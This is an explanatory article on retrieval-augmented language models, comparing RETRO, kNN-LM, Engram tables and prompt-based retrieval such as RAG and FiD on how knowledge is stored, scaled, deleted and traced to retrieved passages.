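Copying also becomes less reliable as a model writes. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* found that as a generated text grew longer, the neighbours spread their probability more widely over tokens, and that this uncertainty grew faster than the model's own. This is probably because the search uses text the model has written, which resembles the stored human text less and less. The study also tested TRIME, a similar model that trains with its database. Retrieval lowered TRIME's perplexity from 17.0 to 15.5, but its texts scored no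 better on an automatic measure of similarity to human writing.

RETRO's results look partly similar to kNN-LM's. In NVIDIA's comparison, retrieval greatly reduced perplexity but barely raised accuracy or the ratings people gave its texts, as one would expect if most of the benefit came from copied words. But we can't assume RETRO shares kNN-LM's failures, because its layers can compare a passage with the whole question before the model predicts a word. kNN-LM would add weight to "Michael Shanks" regardless of the question's details about *Twin Peaks*.

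### Is choosing the right name mere copying?

Recent experiments on ordinary language models suggest that even copying a name takes several steps. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B short texts containing a name, each followed by a question whose answer was that name. They then prevented the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that produces the answer attend to it directly. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" instead of "Orwell". It evidently still had information about who was meant but could not reproduce the exact word. In some prompts it gave a wrong name altogether. Identifying a person and copying the name are therefore partly separate computations, and both depend on context.

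In Qwen3-8B, almost all of the attention that retrieved the name was in the second half of the network. This fits DeepMind's finding that a small RETRO kept about 95% of its gain from retrieval when only the last layer had access to the passages. By that layer, RETRO's encoder has already related the words of each passage to one another. The comparison is loose, though, because Qwen3-8B had the name in its prompt and has no separate encoder.

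Copying may also compete with recall from the weights. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied models that answer questions with the help of a supplied text. By adding steering vectors (lists of numbers that push a network towards a certain behaviour), they could make the models copy from the text or answer from memory instead. Making the models copy was easy and worked at several places in the input, while restoring recall was more fragile. A model that switches between two sources in this way isn't necessarily combining them.

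Some of RETRO's examples may require more than copying. The article on the 2021 final of the All-Ireland football championship describes "Ulster champions Tyrone", and retrieval made "Tyrone" much more probable. The retrieved passages were about the 2018 final, in which Dublin beat Tyrone. They named both teams but did not mention that Tyrone is in Ulster and Dublin is not. To prefer "Tyrone" after "Ulster champions", the model would have had to combine a name from the passages with geography from its weights. But Borgeaud and colleagues reported only the change in loss on the correct word, so the passages may have raised the probability of "Dublin" just as much, in which case the model was only copying names.

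In the article on the Tokyo Paralympics, the model had to select the dates that fitted the word "originally". The article states that the Games took place a year later, then gives the original schedule, 25 August to 6 September 2020. One passage was written before the postponement and presented the 2020 dates as the plan, while the other gave both sets of dates. The model took a true fact from its passages.

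"Publishers Weekly" is different, because no passage mentioned that the magazine had reviewed *Great Circle*. The passages showed only that articles on books often quote it. The model made a good guess about how such an article would continue, and it would have had the same reason to guess *Publishers Weekly* if another magazine had reviewed the book. Choosing the name took some understanding of the context, so the model did more than copy. But the lower loss on those two words is no evidence that the database supplied any information about the book.

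## Can knowledge be kept in the database instead of the weights?

With retrieval off, the largest RETRO scores 0.78 bits per byte on C4, the same as the plain transformer that Borgeaud and colleagues trained for comparison. The two networks are about the same size when RETRO's cross-attention layers are skipped, and they differ mainly in that RETRO had a database throughout its training. If that training had moved knowledge out of the weights and into the database, RETRO without retrieval should do worse than the plain transformer. It does equally well, so training with a database seems to have added a memory without removing knowledge from the weights.

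Storing a fact in RETRO's weights still lowers the training loss, even if the database also contains the fact. The loss counts every token, including names and dates that a passage could have supplied. If the weights store the date the Velden clock tower was built, the loss is lower whenever the search fails to find that date. This happens often, because the first chunk of every sequence has no passages, the filter removes the document the model is learning from, and suitable passages can arrive 64 tokens late.

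The equal scores don't prove that both networks store the same facts. Two scores that round to 0.78 can differ by almost 0.01 bits per byte, or about 0.04 bits per token at four bytes per token. RETRO could give one token in 25 half the probability that the plain model does and still match it after rounding. If those tokens were mostly rare names and dates, the database would have replaced much of the network's factual knowledge. RETRO could also have lost some facts and used the freed capacity to predict ordinary words better. Asking both models factual questions without retrieved passages would be a better test than comparing their average loss.

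RETRO's question-answering results suggest that it still relied on its weights. After further training on Natural Questions, it answered 45.5% correctly with 20 retrieved passages, compared with 30.4% for a plain model without retrieval. FiD, another system that reads passages through an encoder, reached 51.4%. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that FiD relied more on its encoder and suggested that future work look for ways to force RETRO to do the same.

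### A scaling law for training and retrieval

A developer with a fixed amount of text can train on it, put it in the database, or do both. Singh and colleagues compared these uses with six sizes of OLMo-2, an openly published model design. They trained the models on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and built databases of up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection. Some databases contained only text that the model had never seen, and others reused its training text. On nine sets of questions, the researchers measured the perplexity of the correct answer, calculated per character, and fitted this formula to the results:

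L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η · R/10⁹)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the database. P is the perplexity without retrieval:

P(N, D) = A · (N/10⁹)^(−α) + B · (D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

The term with A shrinks as the model grows, the term with B shrinks as it trains on more text, and L₀ is the perplexity that would remain with unlimited model size and training text. The part after the minus sign in the first formula is the gain from retrieval. C sets the overall size of the gain, and η sets how quickly it grows with the database. If the exponent δ is positive, smaller models gain more, and if the exponent ζ is positive, models with less training per parameter gain more.

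The fitted exponents vary widely between question sets. The table shows the gains that some of them imply for a database of fixed size, with the original model's gain set to 1.

| Questions | δ | Gain with a tenth of the parameters | ζ | Gain after ten times as much training per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.81 | 6.5 | 0.39 | 0.4 |
| Natural Questions | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.26 | 0.6 |
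| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.34 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.43 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 1.8 |

On seven of the nine datasets, retrieval helped most where the weights probably held the least knowledge. We would expect this pattern if the database and the weights supplied much the same knowledge. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, whose questions require everyday knowledge or several steps of inference.

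The formula's average error was 6.3% on results held out of the fit. The error was 7.0% when the retrieval term did not depend on the model's size and training, and 9.2% without a retrieval term. The effect of retrieval therefore does depend on the model, but this dependence accounts for a small part of the fit.

On every set of questions, η reached the highest value the researchers allowed, one million. At that value, each doubling of the database adds the same small amount, about 5% of what the first billion tokens provide. This fits the finding that one database token per parameter was typically enough for 91% of the gain. Even the smallest databases tested provided most of the gain, so the experiment can't show where it begins.

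The larger models kept 72–92% of the gain from retrieval when they searched their own training text, so the database helped mainly by making information they had already seen easier to use. The remaining advantage of searching unseen text was largest in lightly trained models and mostly approached zero as training continued.

### Can a database replace training?

Singh and colleagues also used their formula to calculate how many extra training tokens would have given the same improvement as one token in the database. For Natural Questions, the answer was 0.2 for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 14 at a hundred. Across all question sets, a database token became worth more than a training token at around five training tokens per parameter. The ratio rises because a model learns less from each new token as training continues. A high ratio doesn't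 mean that the database improves the model much, and it doesn't account for the computation needed to build and search the database.

Larger models gained more in accuracy, and so did better-trained ones. When the formula was fitted to error rates on six multiple-choice sets, both exponents were negative on all six. The reversal already appeared when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer relative to the other choices, before counting answers as right or wrong. Telling the right answer from wrong ones on the same subject seems to take knowledge or skill that a larger network has in its weights. A small network with a database is therefore a poor substitute for a large one on these tasks, even where it gains more in perplexity.

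On open questions, the models were too weak for a similar comparison, because their rate of exactly correct answers hardly changed. In one case, a model asked when anyone was last on the moon answered "200 years ago" without retrieved passages and 1972 with them. For school arithmetic problems, the search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, and retrieval barely helped, even when the search query included the correct answer.

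### Why did RETRO keep gaining?

If Singh and colleagues' formula held for databases as large as RETRO's, expanding the database from 20 billion to 1.75 trillion tokens would increase the gain by only about a quarter. For the largest RETRO, expanding it from 18 billion to 1.75 trillion tokens increased the gain about twelvefold.

The two studies differ in method as well as in what they scored (whole web pages for RETRO, answers to questions for Singh and colleagues). Singh and colleagues' models were not trained with retrieved passages. They received five passages once, at the start, in pieces of up to 900 tokens that could fill the whole input. RETRO was trained with retrieved passages and gets new ones every 64 tokens, so it has many chances to find a page that matches a particular stretch of text.

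The two systems may also have benefited from different kinds of passages. When Singh and colleagues inspected the search results for factual questions, the passages were often on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Such passages are easy to find even in a small database, whereas the near-copies that can help RETRO are rare. This would explain why the two curves differ, but no one has run both systems on the same databases and test.

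*Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) uses ordinary language models with a database closer to RETRO's in size. The database, MassiveDS, contains 1.4 trillion tokens of general web pages and specialised text. Its text, embeddings and index are public, whereas RETRO's database was private. On tasks that require knowledge, a small model with this database could beat larger models without one. Models with retrieval also did better for the same amount of training computation, because indexing text takes less computation than training on it. A large database can therefore partly substitute for additional parameters, even without RETRO's special layers.

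*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* supports the finding about text the model has already seen. It estimates that, overall, retrieving from standard training datasets improved MMLU exam results as much as training with about five times the computation. The gains on MMLU, SimpleQA and a set of mathematics problems persisted after the researchers removed test material from the data. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score rose by 10 percentage points when it also used extra computation to work through the retrieved passages. However, all these models still train on every token in the ordinary way, so their weights can also store the facts in the database.

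### Leaving facts out of the loss

A developer can discourage a network from memorising a fact by not rewarding it for predicting that fact. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, did this for names, dates and similar details, and left general knowledge and language to the weights. For example, their model looks up Napoleon's date of birth, birthplace and mother's name, but its weights hold the general knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere.

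Their database contains facts instead of passages. Each entry links an entity and a relation to a value, such as "Napoleon, birth date" to "August 15, 1769". OpenAI's GPT-4o marked such facts in a small sample of texts, and a smaller model learned from these examples to mark facts throughout a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced 54.6 million entries. The smaller model also inserted a look-up into the training text just before each fact. After "Napoleon was born on", the text contains a query for Napoleon's birth date, then the value from the database, and then the date again as part of the sentence.

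The training loss is the usual one for next-token prediction, except that it leaves out the returned value and the marker that closes the look-up. The model therefore has to learn to write the query, but not to predict the returned date. The loss does include the date in the sentence itself, but the model can copy that from the returned value just before it, so knowing Napoleon's birthday doesn't lower the loss by much.

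Whenever the model is about to state such a fact, it produces a query. A program then compares the query's embedding with the stored entries and inserts the value of the closest match, or the word "unknown" if nothing is similar enough.

Zhao and colleagues trained four small models this way and four plain ones on the same text. They scored biographies by the percentage of claims that a reference source supported. They scored short factual statements by how often the right word was among the first five words the model wrote.

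| Parameters | Biographies: plain | With database | Database off | Statements: plain | With database | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 10.7 | 20.6 | 14.9 | 41.2 | 54.6 | 32.0 |
| 176M | 10.1 | 30.6 | 11.3 | 46.3 | 54.1 | 34.9 |
| 355M | 14.4 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 44.9 | 58.7 | 36.4 |
| 382M | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |

With its database, the 382-million-parameter model scored close to Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 34.0 on biographies and 60.5 on statements. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it was trained only on Wikipedia and both tests draw on the kind of facts found there. On five general language tests, the models with look-ups did about as well as those without.

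The columns with the database off show a different result from RETRO with retrieval off. On statements, all four models scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below the plain models. Leaving values out of the loss apparently kept some facts out of the weights. The biographies are weaker evidence, since the two smallest models beat the plain ones even with the database off. Some of the drop on statements may also come from disrupting the models, which had learned to look facts up at these points and had no training in continuing without an answer.

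Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights. The largest of the four models still completed 38.5% of the statements without its database. Some are easy to guess, such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …" (the answer is "actor"). The model may have learned others during training because the marking program missed them and left them in the loss like any other text.

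In a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the plain 382-million-parameter model described him as a pop singer's first album. The model with look-ups got his profession, national team and birth date from the database. But when it looked up the year he joined a club, the database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model generated "2013" itself. A reader who can see the look-up can tell that the year didn't come from the database.

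Short entries also cover less than whole passages. When the researchers gave OpenAI's 355-million-parameter GPT-2 four Wikipedia passages in its prompt, it completed 75.8% of the statements, compared with 58.7% for their own model of that size. GPT-2 did slightly worse on biographies, scoring 20.1 against 23.9.

### Deleting facts from the database

If a fact is only in the database, deleting the entry should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They adapted Llama 3.2 1B to use look-ups, trained it on all 200 authors, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the edited model's answers from those of a model that had never trained on the deleted authors, which was the standard of success. The edited model also did as well as before on everything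 else. NPO, a leading method that makes a model forget by training its weights further, reduced the model's general performance.

The researchers also tracked the loss on the values during training. With ordinary training, this loss fell quickly as the model memorised the values. When the values were left out of the training objective, the loss on them stayed high, which is more direct evidence that the weights hadn't absorbed them.

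TOFU is close to the best case for this method. The authors are fictional, so Llama's weights could not have contained facts about them beforehand, and GPT-4o had marked the whole dataset, so the test assumes that every fact was in the database. A real person's birthplace may appear in thousands of documents, including in phrases such as "the Corsican general" that a marking program could easily miss. The result shows that deletion works for facts that were never in the weights, but it doesn't show whether deletion gives people control over facts that were.

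### What if the model already knows the facts?

Few developers would train a large model from scratch just to keep facts out of it. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) instead taught already trained Qwen 3 models to query existing collections of facts, using YAGO for general knowledge and PrimeKG for medicine. GPT-5 mini wrote training texts from sampled facts, with a query before each fact, and the loss again excluded the returned values. In 10% of the queries, they replaced the value with a failure signal so that the models learned to answer from their weights when a query failed.

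This makes the system more robust, but it relies on the weights still containing facts, and the results with an empty collection show that they do. Averaged over four model sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, KARLA's perplexity on the YAGO texts was 5.89 with the full collection and 7.40 with an empty one. Models trained on the same texts without queries scored 7.03. KARLA's perplexity with an empty collection was thus only about 5% higher than theirs, even though it includes the penalty for writing queries that return nothing.

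The gain with the full collection should be interpreted with care, because the perplexity calculation leaves out the values the model receives, which made up 22% of the tokens in the YAGO texts. The test texts were also written from facts in the collection, which is the most favourable condition for looking them up. Still, the look-ups lowered perplexity by more than the queries raised it, and the smallest model with look-ups had a slightly lower perplexity (7.09) than a model nearly three times its size without them (7.28). Crespin and colleagues also report that their models follow the collection when it contradicts what the models learned earlier. The old fact remains in the weights, however.

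### Memory tables without text

Another approach moves knowledge out of the main network but stores it in a table of learned vectors, which people can't read. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced such a table, called Engram, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Engram looks up vectors using the exact tokens just before the current position, whereas RETRO searches by similarity of meaning. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram tables at two layers.

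At every position, the program takes the last two, three and four tokens. A fixed formula called a hash function turns each of these short sequences into row numbers, and the program reads one row from each of 24 tables, eight for each sequence length. There are far more possible sequences than rows, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Using eight tables per length, each with its own hash function, makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows. The program joins the rows into one long vector and multiplies it by trained matrices to get a key k and a value v. In Engram's original form, the layer then adds

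gate · v,  where gate = σ(h · k / √d)

to the network's own vector. Here h is a normalised copy of that vector, k is normalised too, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the stored content doesn't fit the context, the gate can reduce its influence to almost nothing, which RETRO's softmax can't do directly. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

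These tables hold a large part of the model's factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues set every entry to zero and tested the models again:

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about little-known subjects) | 52.4 → 15.6 | 39.6 → 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 → 68.4 | 75.4 → 65.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 → 23.4 | 32.9 → 27.8 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 89.5 → 81.4 | 88.8 → 84.3 |

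Without its Engram tables, DeepSeek's model lost about 70% of its PopQA accuracy. Its answers were still well formed but contained wrong facts. RETRO, run without its database, performed no worse on average than a plain model. The difference makes sense because Engram's tables are always available during training, so the network can come to depend on them. The drop may therefore overstate how much knowledge the tables hold, since the network was never trained to work without them. Chen and colleagues also had no plain model of the same size for comparison.

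DeepSeek's tables have 768 million rows and take up 203 gigabytes, about 40% of the whole model. Since the row numbers depend only on the tokens, the program can work them out in advance and keep the tables in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU.

Engram separates knowledge from most of the computation, as RETRO was meant to do, but it lacks the other advantages of a text database. Its tables are weights looked up by address, so nobody can open a row and read that Anthony Burgess wrote *The Pianoplayers*. That fact is spread over many rows, and an editor can't simply delete the fact because each row may also serve unrelated phrases. Zhoubian and colleagues' survey classes Engram as an explicit memory that changes only during training.

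Two later designs fill the table without learning it from scratch. In *Memory Grafting* (2026), Cheng, Guan and colleagues ran a trained model over 3 million common phrases of two to four tokens and saved its internal vectors as a fixed table for each of two layers. The new model looks for the longest phrase that matches exactly and, if none does, uses an ordinary Engram table. With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, it averaged 53.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.4% for Engram alone and 52.0% without a table. At 0.92 billion parameters, Engram alone did slightly worse than no table (45.0% against 45.6%), while the best version with saved vectors reached 47.0%. Most of these benchmarks test reading and everyday reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence of where facts are stored.

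*TF-Engram* (2026) describes a table that can be attached to a finished model without training that model further. A program collects phrases from a body of text, and a separate encoder turns each into a vector. Adding this table to Qwen3-0.6B raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.4. Each phrase has its own entry, so operators can extend the table with new text and could in principle remove a phrase. But the entry for a phrase such as "quantum field theory" is a single vector, so it contains no sentence that an editor could change to correct one mistaken claim about the subject.

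## Why do most systems put retrieved text in the prompt instead?

Most systems today put retrieved passages in the model's prompt, next to the user's question. The network needs no new layers for this, because its self-attention already lets each token draw on the text before it. Before RETRO, researchers were already giving models retrieved text as input, but they trained the models to use it.

### Four systems trained to use retrieved text

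Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, described a Google system built on BERT that fills in missing words. For a sentence such as "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", a retriever picks passages from Wikipedia. The network reads the sentence together with each passage as one sequence and predicts the missing word. The final prediction is a weighted average:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

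Here x is the sentence, y the missing word and z a passage. The retriever sets the weight p(z | x) for each passage, so training can improve the retriever as well as the network. Suppose two passages each have a weight of 0.5, and the network gives the correct word, "pound", a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The average is 0.5, so training raises the weight of the first passage and lowers that of the second. RETRO's frozen BERT can't learn in this way. But REALM's stored embeddings went out of date as the retriever changed, so the program had to recompute them every several hundred training steps.

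Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined each passage to the question and gave the combined text to BART, a pretrained 400-million-parameter network that takes one text as input and generates another. Then they trained BART, along with the part of the retriever that embeds questions, on pairs of questions and answers. The embeddings of the 21 million Wikipedia passages stayed fixed, so they didn't have to rebuild the index during training. On Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, where a system that can only extract answers from passages would have scored zero.

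RAG runs BART on each passage separately and averages the predictions, so BART never processes two passages together. In Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), the system from *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020), the encoder also processes each passage separately, along with the question, but the decoder (the half that writes the answer) can attend to all the encoded passages at once. Encoding the passages separately saves computation, as it does in RETRO. However, FiD's encoder is half of a full pretrained model, while RETRO's has only two layers.

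Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) combined this kind of network with a retriever that also learns. They reported that their model, Atlas, reached over 42% accuracy on Natural Questions after training on only 64 examples, 3 points better than a model with about 50 times as many parameters (540 billion).

### Skipping the training

Ram and colleagues at AI21 Labs left the language model unchanged and placed one retrieved passage in front of its input. On Wikitext-103, with the test articles removed from the database, this lowered the perplexity per word of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 from 26.3 to 21.5. A GPT-2 more than twice as large scored 22.0 without retrieval. Some stronger models benefited less. Perplexity fell from 9.9 to 8.8 for Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and only from 6.3 to 6.1 for the 33-billion version.

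The two approaches differ in several ways:

| | RETRO | Passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Training needed | The encoder and cross-attention layers | None, though training can help |
| When searches happen | After every 64 tokens | Usually before the answer; some systems search again while writing |
| Processing of each passage | A two-layer encoder, then cross-attention | Every layer of the main network |
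| Layers that can read passages | Every third layer, from layer 6 or 9 | All layers |
| Space in the model's input | None | The full length of each passage |

RETRO can therefore use far more retrieved text for the same computation. A full sequence of 2,048 tokens has 32 chunks, and RETRO retrieves two passages for each chunk, or 8,192 tokens in total. Putting that text in the prompt would make the input five times longer, and every layer would have to process it.

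Replacing passages also takes less computation in RETRO. As a transformer generates text, it stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If a program replaces a passage at the start of the prompt after the transformer has generated 1,000 tokens, the transformer has to process the new passage and everything after it again, including those 1,000 tokens. In RETRO, new passages affect only later text, so the earlier tokens don't have to be processed again. A prompt-based system can avoid the recomputation by adding new passages at the end, but then its input keeps growing.

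When retrieved passages are in the prompt, a model can apply everything it has learned about using earlier text. Its upper layers can compare the passages with each other and with the question. A developer can also replace the model without training anything, whereas RETRO's cross-attention layers fit only one network, so each new model needs its own training with retrieval.

### Results on Natural Questions

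The most direct published comparison of the approaches is on the Natural Questions dataset. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer, ignoring details such as capital letters and articles. All of these systems had trained on the dataset's questions.

| System | How it receives passages | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's plain 7B model | None | 30.4 |
| NVIDIA's plain GPT | None | 36.1 |
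| REALM | In the input | 40.4 |
| NVIDIA's RETRO | Through the encoder | 40.9 |
| RAG | In the input | 44.5 |
| DeepMind's RETRO | Through the encoder | 45.5 |
| NVIDIA's GPT | Best passage in the prompt | 50.9 |
| FiD | Through a full-size encoder | 51.4 |
| NVIDIA's RETRO++ | Best passage in the prompt, others through the encoder | 54.1 |

The NVIDIA results are the most useful because the models were trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues found that RETRO, which read passages only through its encoder, scored 4.8 points higher than GPT without passages. Putting a single passage in GPT's prompt raised its score by 14.8 points. They then built RETRO++, which moves the best passage from the encoder to the main network's input. It scored 13.2 points higher than their ordinary RETRO, so the passage was evidently much more useful in the input than in the encoder.

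RETRO++ also beat GPT with a passage in its prompt, by 3.2 points, and Wang and colleagues took this as support for pretraining with retrieval. But GPT received only the top-ranked passage, while RETRO++ received others as well. Asked who invented the first home video security system, GPT answered "Sanders Associates", a defence contractor described in the top passage. RETRO++ correctly answered Marie Van Brittan Brown, the subject of the third passage. GPT might have found the name too if its prompt had included that passage, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from RETRO's design. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT scored 60.9, RETRO++ 66.7 and FiD 67.6.

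### When models haven't trained for the task

Passages in the prompt can also make a model worse. Wang and colleagues tested GPT models, without further training, on HellaSwag questions preceded by the top passage from RETRO's search. The largest model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 24.1%, and all four sizes scored between 24% and 25.2%, close to random guessing among the four possible answers. The researchers suggest that the passages were noisy and that GPT relied on them too heavily.

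By contrast, Ram and colleagues' untuned models predicted text better when a retrieved passage was placed before it. Ram and colleagues searched for passages by shared words and tested how well the models continued long texts, a task where related passages are more likely to help. It is also surprising that one irrelevant passage would reduce a fairly capable model to guessing. The format used to combine passage and question in that experiment may have contributed, but the researchers did not test others. The result shows that in-prompt retrieval can fail badly without training, at least with passages chosen by RETRO's retriever.

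Ficek, Zeng and Kuchaiev (2024), in *GPT vs RETRO*, made a fairer comparison. They gave both kinds of model the same five passages per question, in the prompt for GPT and through cross-attention for RETRO. The six tests included Natural Questions, questions about long documents and summaries of meetings. These are the average scores of the largest models:

| | GPT 43B, passages in the prompt | RETRO 48B, passages through cross-attention |
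|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.65 | 21.79 |
| After training with LoRA | 43.72 | 37.41 |

LoRA adapts a model by training small added matrices while its original weights stay fixed. RETRO did better than GPT without LoRA, probably because its pretraining had already taught it to use retrieved passages, but GPT did better on all six tests when LoRA was used. LoRA itself doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT also did better when all the weights were trained. The 8.5-billion-parameter GPT then averaged 42.02, and its RETRO counterpart averaged 31.73.

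The scores without further training are weak evidence of how well the models read. Both of the largest models scored close to zero on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on which guessing should score much higher, so they must often have failed to answer in the required form. In one example, a smaller RETRO gave the correct answer in the wrong format. Once both models had learned the task, receiving passages in the prompt was clearly better. Ficek and colleagues suggest that GPT had more to gain from the training because it had not trained with retrieval before.

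### InstructRetro and the removable encoder

NVIDIA's 2023 *InstructRetro* project tested whether the lower perplexity of a large retrofitted model would carry over to practical tasks. Wang and colleagues compared their 48-billion-parameter RETRO with the 43-billion-parameter GPT it was built from. Both had trained on the same additional 100 billion tokens, but only RETRO used retrieval.

Retrieval added 2.58% to the GPU hours for the model's entire training. The stage with retrieval took 31% more GPU hours than the same stage without it, but it covered only a twelfth of the training tokens. Including the work of embedding the database would raise the increase to about 3.1%, which is still small.

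The researchers then trained both models to follow instructions, using 128,000 examples, and tested them on new tasks with the relevant text in the prompt. They tested the RETRO model both with its encoder on, so that it also received two passages through cross-attention, and with the encoder off, which left an ordinary 43-billion-parameter transformer that had been trained with retrieval. The table gives exact-match scores for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and F1 scores, which allow partial credit, for the others.

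| Test | Plain GPT 43B | Retrieval-trained, encoder off | Retrieval-trained, encoder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

Training with retrieval improved the model's results even when it ran without the encoder. Without the encoder, the RETRO model beat the plain GPT by an average of 7% on eight short-answer tests and 10% on four tests with longer answers (both relative to GPT's scores). Its average gain on three summarisation tests was 16%, mostly because its score on one of them, on government reports, was 39% higher. Its scores on the other two were 4–5% higher.

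Wang and colleagues suggest that training with retrieval made the main network better at using information in its context. The plain GPT was trained on the same additional text, so more data can't explain the difference. But the study didn't test a GPT trained on that text with related passages in its prompt, which might have learned the same skill without RETRO's added layers.

The encoder may still be useful, even though scores were nearly equal with it on and off. It was off during instruction tuning, so only the main network changed, and the two parts may no longer have worked well together. Both versions also had the relevant text in the prompt, which left little for the encoder to add. A fair test would keep the encoder on during instruction tuning and then supply the passages through it alone.

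Ficek and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they applied LoRA to two 9.5-billion-parameter RETRO models. The one that NVIDIA had already instruction-tuned averaged 24.29 on the six tests, compared with 34.24 for the other. Instruction tuning with the encoder off may have made it harder for the model to learn to use passages from the encoder, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

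### What current assistants do

Current assistants mostly get outside text through their prompts. When an assistant has a search tool, the model writes a query, and a separate program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input as text. The model can then answer or search again with a better query. RETRO, by contrast, always searches with its latest 64 tokens, even when it doesn't need more information. Users can also upload documents to an assistant, and the program adds them to the input in full or as selected passages.

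Longer inputs have made it more practical to put retrieved text in the prompt. GPT-3 could accept only 2,048 tokens, so a few passages filled much of that space. Many current models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for whole books. Research has largely taken the same approach. In their 2026 review of earlier work, Singh and colleagues write that much of the RAG literature concerns factual accuracy at test time, and they name REALM, RETRO and Atlas as systems that bring retrieval into pretraining. In their own experiments, they put the passages in the prompt.

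No developer of a leading assistant has announced that it uses RETRO-style layers, but some may use them, since the companies keep many details of their networks secret. NVIDIA released a 48-billion-parameter model that was the largest language model pretrained with retrieval when its paper appeared, but the company's researchers recommended running it without the encoder. DeepSeek's Engram builds a memory into the layers of a recent large model, but that memory supplies learned vectors instead of retrieved text.

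In 2023, Ram and colleagues attributed RETRO's limited adoption to the need to change the network and train it specially. Putting retrieved text in the prompt works even with a model available only through an online interface, where customers can't change the network. NVIDIA had difficulty finding passages for its instruction-tuning examples, which suggests another obstacle, since a RETRO assistant would need such passages at every stage of training.

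Other explanations are plausible, but developers have not confirmed them. Models became able to accept longer inputs, which reduced the need for a separate route into the network, and with search tools the model can trigger a search itself. The question-answering results also gave developers little reason to take on the extra work. RETRO uses less computation per passage, but that would matter most to a system that fetches new text every few dozen tokens, and an assistant may need only a few searches for a whole answer.

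## Do the retrieved passages show why the model wrote what it did?

Anyone running RETRO can print the passages that the model received for each chunk it writes. Borgeaud and colleagues argued that this gives people more insight into the output, since they can "directly visualise or modify the neighbours" (the retrieved passages). They also wrote in DeepMind's announcement that RETRO "increases the interpretability of model predictions". Their evidence is a set of sample texts printed beside the passages. They did not test whether reading the passages helps people predict or explain the model's behaviour.

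### Beavers, Hamlet and the digits of pi

In these samples, each token's colour shows its overlap with the passages retrieved using the previous chunk, from no match to a shared run of five or more tokens. The passages are coloured the same way, so readers can find the shared words in both texts. A text that the model wrote from the same prompt with retrieval off appears beside them.

One prompt is the opening of *Hamlet*, up to Bernardo's second speech. With retrieval off, the model wrote imitation Shakespeare in which Francisco is "sick of grief" and repeats "Approach me not". With retrieval on, it continued the real scene almost word for word. Both passages retrieved for the first chunk contained that scene, and the matches run for whole speeches. The model didn't copy every token, though. It left out a stray footnote number that appeared in the middle of a line in one later passage.

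The beaver sample copies its retrieved passages less closely. With retrieval on, the model stayed on the subject, but it wrote that beavers build "their houses called beaver dams", although both passages call the homes lodges. In the next chunk, it wrote that beavers use their teeth "to gnaw at rocks". One of the passages it had just received describes beavers picking up rocks and sticks, then gnawing at trees. The model might have merged the two phrases. DeepMind's researchers had this kind of insight in mind, but the explanation is a guess, because a language model can also garble a sentence about beavers without retrieval.

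A third prompt gave the first 100 digits of pi. The plain transformer got only two more digits right, while RETRO retrieved the number and continued it correctly. A model can't infer the digits of pi from context, so a long match is good evidence that the digits came from the retrieved passage, and much stronger evidence than a match on "flat tails".

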